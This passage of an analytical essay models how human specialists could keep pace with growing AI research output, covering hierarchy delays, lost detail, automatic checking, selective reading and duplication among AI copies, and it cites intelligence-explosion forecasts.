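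A hierarchy does much better if coordination time depends on the number of levels rather than the number of people. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of team size, so the formula becomes

T(n) = cE/n + k ln n.

The fastest team then has cE/k members and takes k + k ln(cE/k) hours. With k = 10, each tenfold increase in the team adds about 23 hours. The table compares this hierarchy with teams in which everyone coordinates with everyone, and shows what happens if the number of experts can't change.

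| Arrangement | Experts before | Delay before | Experts after output rises 100-fold | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone coordinates with everyone | 100 | 100 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| The same, with a fixed number of experts | 100 | 100 hours | 100 | 5,050 hours |
| Hierarchy | 500 | 72 hours | 50,000 | 118 hours |
| Hierarchy with a fixed number of experts | 500 | 72 hours | 500 | 1,062 hours |

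The larger hierarchy takes 118 hours, which is also over the 100-hour limit, but it could still keep pace with the output while staying about five days behind it. Much of the coordination time in a hierarchy is spent waiting for reports to move up, and people at the bottom can read the next batch in the meantime. A group whose members all have to talk to each other can't do this, because the talking takes up their working hours.

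The hierarchy avoids a long delay only if the number of experts rises as fast as the output. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems can do all AI research, efficiency improvements at today's pace would multiply the automated research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, an average of about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the 500 experts in the example would also need seven decades to become 50,000. The group in which everyone coordinates would reach its 1,000 experts after 35 years, but would then take ten times as long to understand each batch.

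If the number of experts can't change, reading time rises in proportion to output. When output grows a hundredfold, reading time for the fixed group of 100 rises from 50 hours to 5,000, while coordination adds 50 hours in both cases. The main problem is then that the group has too few people, and abolishing all its meetings would shorten the delay by 1%.

Faster reading would reduce both the number of people needed and the delay. If AI assistants cut the time needed to understand each piece by 90%, as in the last row of Liang's table, the group in which everyone coordinates would need 316 people and 316 hours for the larger batch. To keep the team at 100 people and the delay at 100 hours, the assistants would have to cut reading time by 99%, which would exactly offset the rise in output. Specialising could also help if people read faster as their subjects narrow. With Becker and Murphy's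 θ at 0.5, the hundredfold rise in output would lengthen the shortest delay by a factor of 6.3 instead of 10.

### Lost detail, automatic checks and unread output

The hierarchy's delay stays short only if each summary preserves what the next person needs. If each manager has ten subordinates, 500 people fit into four levels and 50,000 into six. If 80% of the important detail survives each step upward, the person at the top receives 51% of it in the smaller hierarchy and 33% in the larger one. Managers can ask for the missing detail, but that takes time the formula doesn't include.

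Detail matters most when results from different divisions conflict. If ten equal divisions report to the person at the top, about nine in ten pairs of readers share only that person as a superior. A conflict between two randomly chosen results would therefore usually go unnoticed unless the summaries that reached the top preserved it or the two readers happened to talk. Putting related subjects in the same division makes such conflicts easier to catch, but someone has to know in advance which results will be related. The hierarchy in the table probably understands less than the smaller group in which everyone talks, even if both finish reading.

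Automatic checking can shorten c, the time people spend on each piece. Liang accepts that a proof checker or a good set of tests could stop checking time from growing with the amount of output. People would still have to decide what they wanted, and the time this takes would keep growing with the job. The benefit also depends on how much of a specialist's time goes on checking. If a specialist spends 80% of it finding errors and 20% learning why the result holds, a perfect checker makes the specialist five times as fast. A fivefold rise in output would use up this one-time gain.

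A fall in c can also be misleading. If software reviewers move on to the next change as soon as the tests pass, the delay shortens and c falls, but because they have stopped trying to understand the code.

People also don't need to understand everything. A computer-checked proof can establish that a theorem is true before anyone has read it, and an engineer can use the theorem safely. Liang therefore goes too far in calling output that people don't understand "noise, not work", but does allow that AI systems might explore without human help in areas where machines can verify the results.

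A much smaller team can finish much sooner if people read only a small part of the output closely. Suppose they closely read 1% of the larger batch, which takes 5,000 hours, the same as before. To choose that 1%, they skim the whole batch at a hundred times the speed of close reading, which takes another 5,000 hours, or half of the total reading time. The fastest team now has 141 people and takes 141 hours, instead of 1,000 people and 1,000 hours.

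Selecting only some results to study works only if a quick look is enough to find the important ones. A lemma that looks dull may support a dozen important theorems, and a small change to one program may affect many others. A specialist may then have to study unselected results to make sense of a selected one. People would therefore need to understand a larger share of the results than they selected, and a larger share still in subjects where results depend heavily on each other.

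### Copies get in each other's way too

The calculations so far have assumed that output rises a hundredfold. Running a hundred times as many copies of a model will probably produce less than a hundred times as many new results, because some copies will make the same discovery. Economists were already studying this problem in human research before AI systems could do research.

Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to theories in which a larger research workforce makes the economy grow permanently faster, since the record of industrialised economies didn't support them. The model that Jones proposed instead is now a common starting point for studying AI research. In one version,

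new ideas per year = δL^pK^q,

where L is the number of researchers, K is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent q describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent p describes how much extra researchers add. (Economists usually write it as λ, which is the coordination cost in Becker and Murphy's formula.) If p is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If p is less than 1, part of the extra effort is wasted.

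In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) call this waste the "stepping on toes" effect. It can be accidental, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies knowingly race each other to patent a more powerful computer chip.

Accidental duplication happens among AI agents as well. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes while rewriting libexpat, a program that reads structured text, in low-level processor instructions. One agent raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42, and a second agent built on that version. Both then chose the same next feature. The first submitted it and scored 8.74, and the second submitted its own version two minutes later with the same score. The second agent had read the shared log at the start of its session but hadn't checked it again.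 The log was accurate, but it recorded only finished attempts, so neither agent could have learned from it what the other was working on.

Estimates of p vary so much that they support very different forecasts.

| Exponent p | New ideas from twice as many researchers | New ideas from 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 2 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 2.5 times |

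*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in a forecast of how AI researchers could speed up technology. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier estimates for human research and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by the amount of labour, which is the closest match to counting AI copies, so 0.2 may be too low for this purpose. Nobody has measured the number for AI.

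Duplication is hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find, because in both cases more researchers produce disappointing results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a parameter for how quickly research gets harder as technology advances, which is 3.1 if there is no duplication (p = 1) and 2.4 if p is 0.75. Dividing p by this parameter gives 0.32 and 0.31 respectively, so both explanations fit the same long-run growth almost equally well. Their predictions differ when the number of researchers suddenly jumps. A hundredfold jump immediately makes research 100 times as fast if p is 1, but only 32 times as fast if p is 0.75.

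Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a similar conclusion about AI companies. They show that, under steady growth, the overall return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. That return includes the effects of both duplication and ideas becoming harder to find. Even the ratio is uncertain, because companies don't publish how they split their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

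Models of AI research apply the same penalty to human researchers and AI copies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), research labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of equivalent AI copies. The model combines this total with the computing power available for experiments, then raises the result to an exponent of at most 1, the "parallelization penalty". A copy that joins a million others is therefore worth no more than a person who joins them. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, which would increase duplication, but a developer could reduce it by assigning each copy a different problem, which rival companies can't do with each other's staff.

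The penalty doesn't necessarily stop AI output from accelerating, because AI researchers can also improve the next generation of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. With any value above 1, a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns, as long as nothing else holds it back. Cunningham and colleagues studied the present, when people still do part of the work. They roughly calculate that AI research would accelerate without extra people or computing power if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual effect at about 9% and rising.

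Duplication among copies may not reduce human specialists' reading much either. The exponent p lowers the number of new ideas but not the number of pages. If a hundred times as many copies produce 32 times as many ideas, they may still produce a hundred times as many proofs, programs and reports, two-thirds of which repeat others. In the example where everyone coordinates, the fastest team would need 562 people and 562 hours if the duplicates were removed first, and 1,000 people and 1,000 hours if it had to read them all. The two agents that rewrote libexpat noticed afterwards that they had duplicated work, and the second filed its version as an independent confirmation of the first. When copies reliably identify duplicates, readers can skip them or use them as a check. But if two copies describe the same idea in different terms, a specialist may have to understand both descriptions before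 recognizing the duplication.
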